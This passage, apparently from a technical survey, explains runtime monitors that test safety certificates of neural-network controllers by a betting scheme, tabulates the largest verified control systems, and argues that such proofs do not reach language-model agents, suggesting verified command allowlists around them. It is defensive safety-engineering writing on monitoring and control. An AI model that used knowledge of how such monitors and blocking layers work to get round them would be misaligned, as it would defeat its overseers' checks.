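The model of the dynamics may also be wrong. Suppose the effect of an action in the running example is an unknown constant g instead of 0.5, so that x' = (1 − g)x + w. The interval |x| ≤ 1 is closed for every g between 0.2 and 1.8, so a single proof covers all these plants. With g = 2.5, disturbances can push the state into the bad region within three steps, as the first section showed. The same approach works for a neural-network model learned from data if the developer can bound the model's error and include it in W, but data give the error only at states where it has been measured. Even a model written by hand may be inaccurate, as in the highway-driving case study of Prebet and colleagues.

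### Testing the certificate during use

If the model may be wrong, a monitor can check the certificate's conditions while the system runs. For a deterministic certificate, one observed step can be enough to reveal a violation. The value of a supermartingale certificate may rise in any single step by chance, so the monitor has to collect evidence over multiple steps.

Giacobbe and colleagues treat this as a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each step, bets part of it that the certificate's value will rise by more than the rule allows on average. As long as the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the monitor's wealth is a supermartingale. The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20 units. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long it runs.

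In one of their examples, a robot moves 0.01 units towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back the same distance with probability 1/4. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, their scoring multiplies that wealth by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step, so the expected factor is exactly 1. If slips become as frequent as forward steps, the wealth grows by about 10 per cent per step on average and typically reaches 20 after some 30 steps.

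Smaller changes take far longer to detect. In a model of a heated building that loses 8 per cent of its heating, the best monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. That monitor gives more weight to past observations from similar states. A monitor that weighted all observations equally raised no alarms. In another test, a controller lost 5 per cent of its force and the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet each of the three monitors detected the change in fewer than half the runs. With a 20 per cent loss, all three detected it in every run, after a median of between 1,349 and 2,264 observations.

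At ten observations a second, 3,043 observations take about five minutes, and a system could enter a bad state before then. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, not that the system is in danger. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the question of how to respond to an alarm to future work.

### The largest systems with all-time proofs

The next table lists the largest examples of several kinds among the all-time proofs described so far.

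| System | Policy network | State | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a crosswind (Daggitt and colleagues) | over 20,000 nodes | 4 variables | a person found the key property by hand |
| Crazy Climber (Gross and Spieker) | 2 layers, 1,024 neurons | 8,192 discrete states | exact finite model, most probable actions only |
| Cruise control (Bacci and colleagues) | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 6 variables | template designed for the task |
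| Simplified aircraft (Song and colleagues) | size not reported here | 6 variables | no disturbance, bad states checked separately |
| Robot arm (Wei and colleagues) | trained with its certificate | 8 variables | small disturbances, 5 to 9.5 hours |

Network size limits some methods, while the size of the state space limits others. The crosswind proof handles a large network because the verification problem has only two inputs and a simple property. The robot arm has the most continuous variables, but its controller and certificate came from a procedure designed to make them verifiable. Among policies trained only for reward, the largest continuous examples have six variables and use small networks. None of these systems takes camera images as input.

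These methods do not cover policies built on language models, which might read a user's request, search the web, run commands on a computer and send messages. A verifier would first have to handle the network itself. Marzari and colleagues name two difficulties with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear, so exact methods for ReLU networks do not apply, and their input is a history of varying length. Large language models have billions of parameters, while the Transformers that the winning tool had so much trouble verifying in the 2026 competition had fewer than 80,000.

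The environment is the more basic obstacle, because even a perfect verifier for the neural network would have no closed loop to verify. An inductive invariant requires an update function f that gives every possible next state, and no such function exists for a human reader, a website or a company's computer network. It also requires a set of bad states, and "the user has been misled" does not define a set that a solver can work with. A disturbance set that included everything a person might type in reply would include replies that lead to bad states under almost any policy.

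Randomness adds to the problem because a language model usually draws each word from a probability distribution that gives every word in its vocabulary some chance. If the probability of a harmful command stays above some fixed minimum at every step, the model will eventually issue it, just as the randomised Crazy Climber policy eventually collides. Removing improbable words before the draw resembles the restriction that Lechner and colleagues place on weights, but they also prove that all the remaining weights are safe.

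Developers can still prove facts about the software around a language model. For example, a program that blocks every command outside a fixed list may be simple enough to verify for all time, provided there is a formal model of what the listed commands do. The proof would hold whatever the language model outputs, much as a shield keeps a system safe without a proof about the network.
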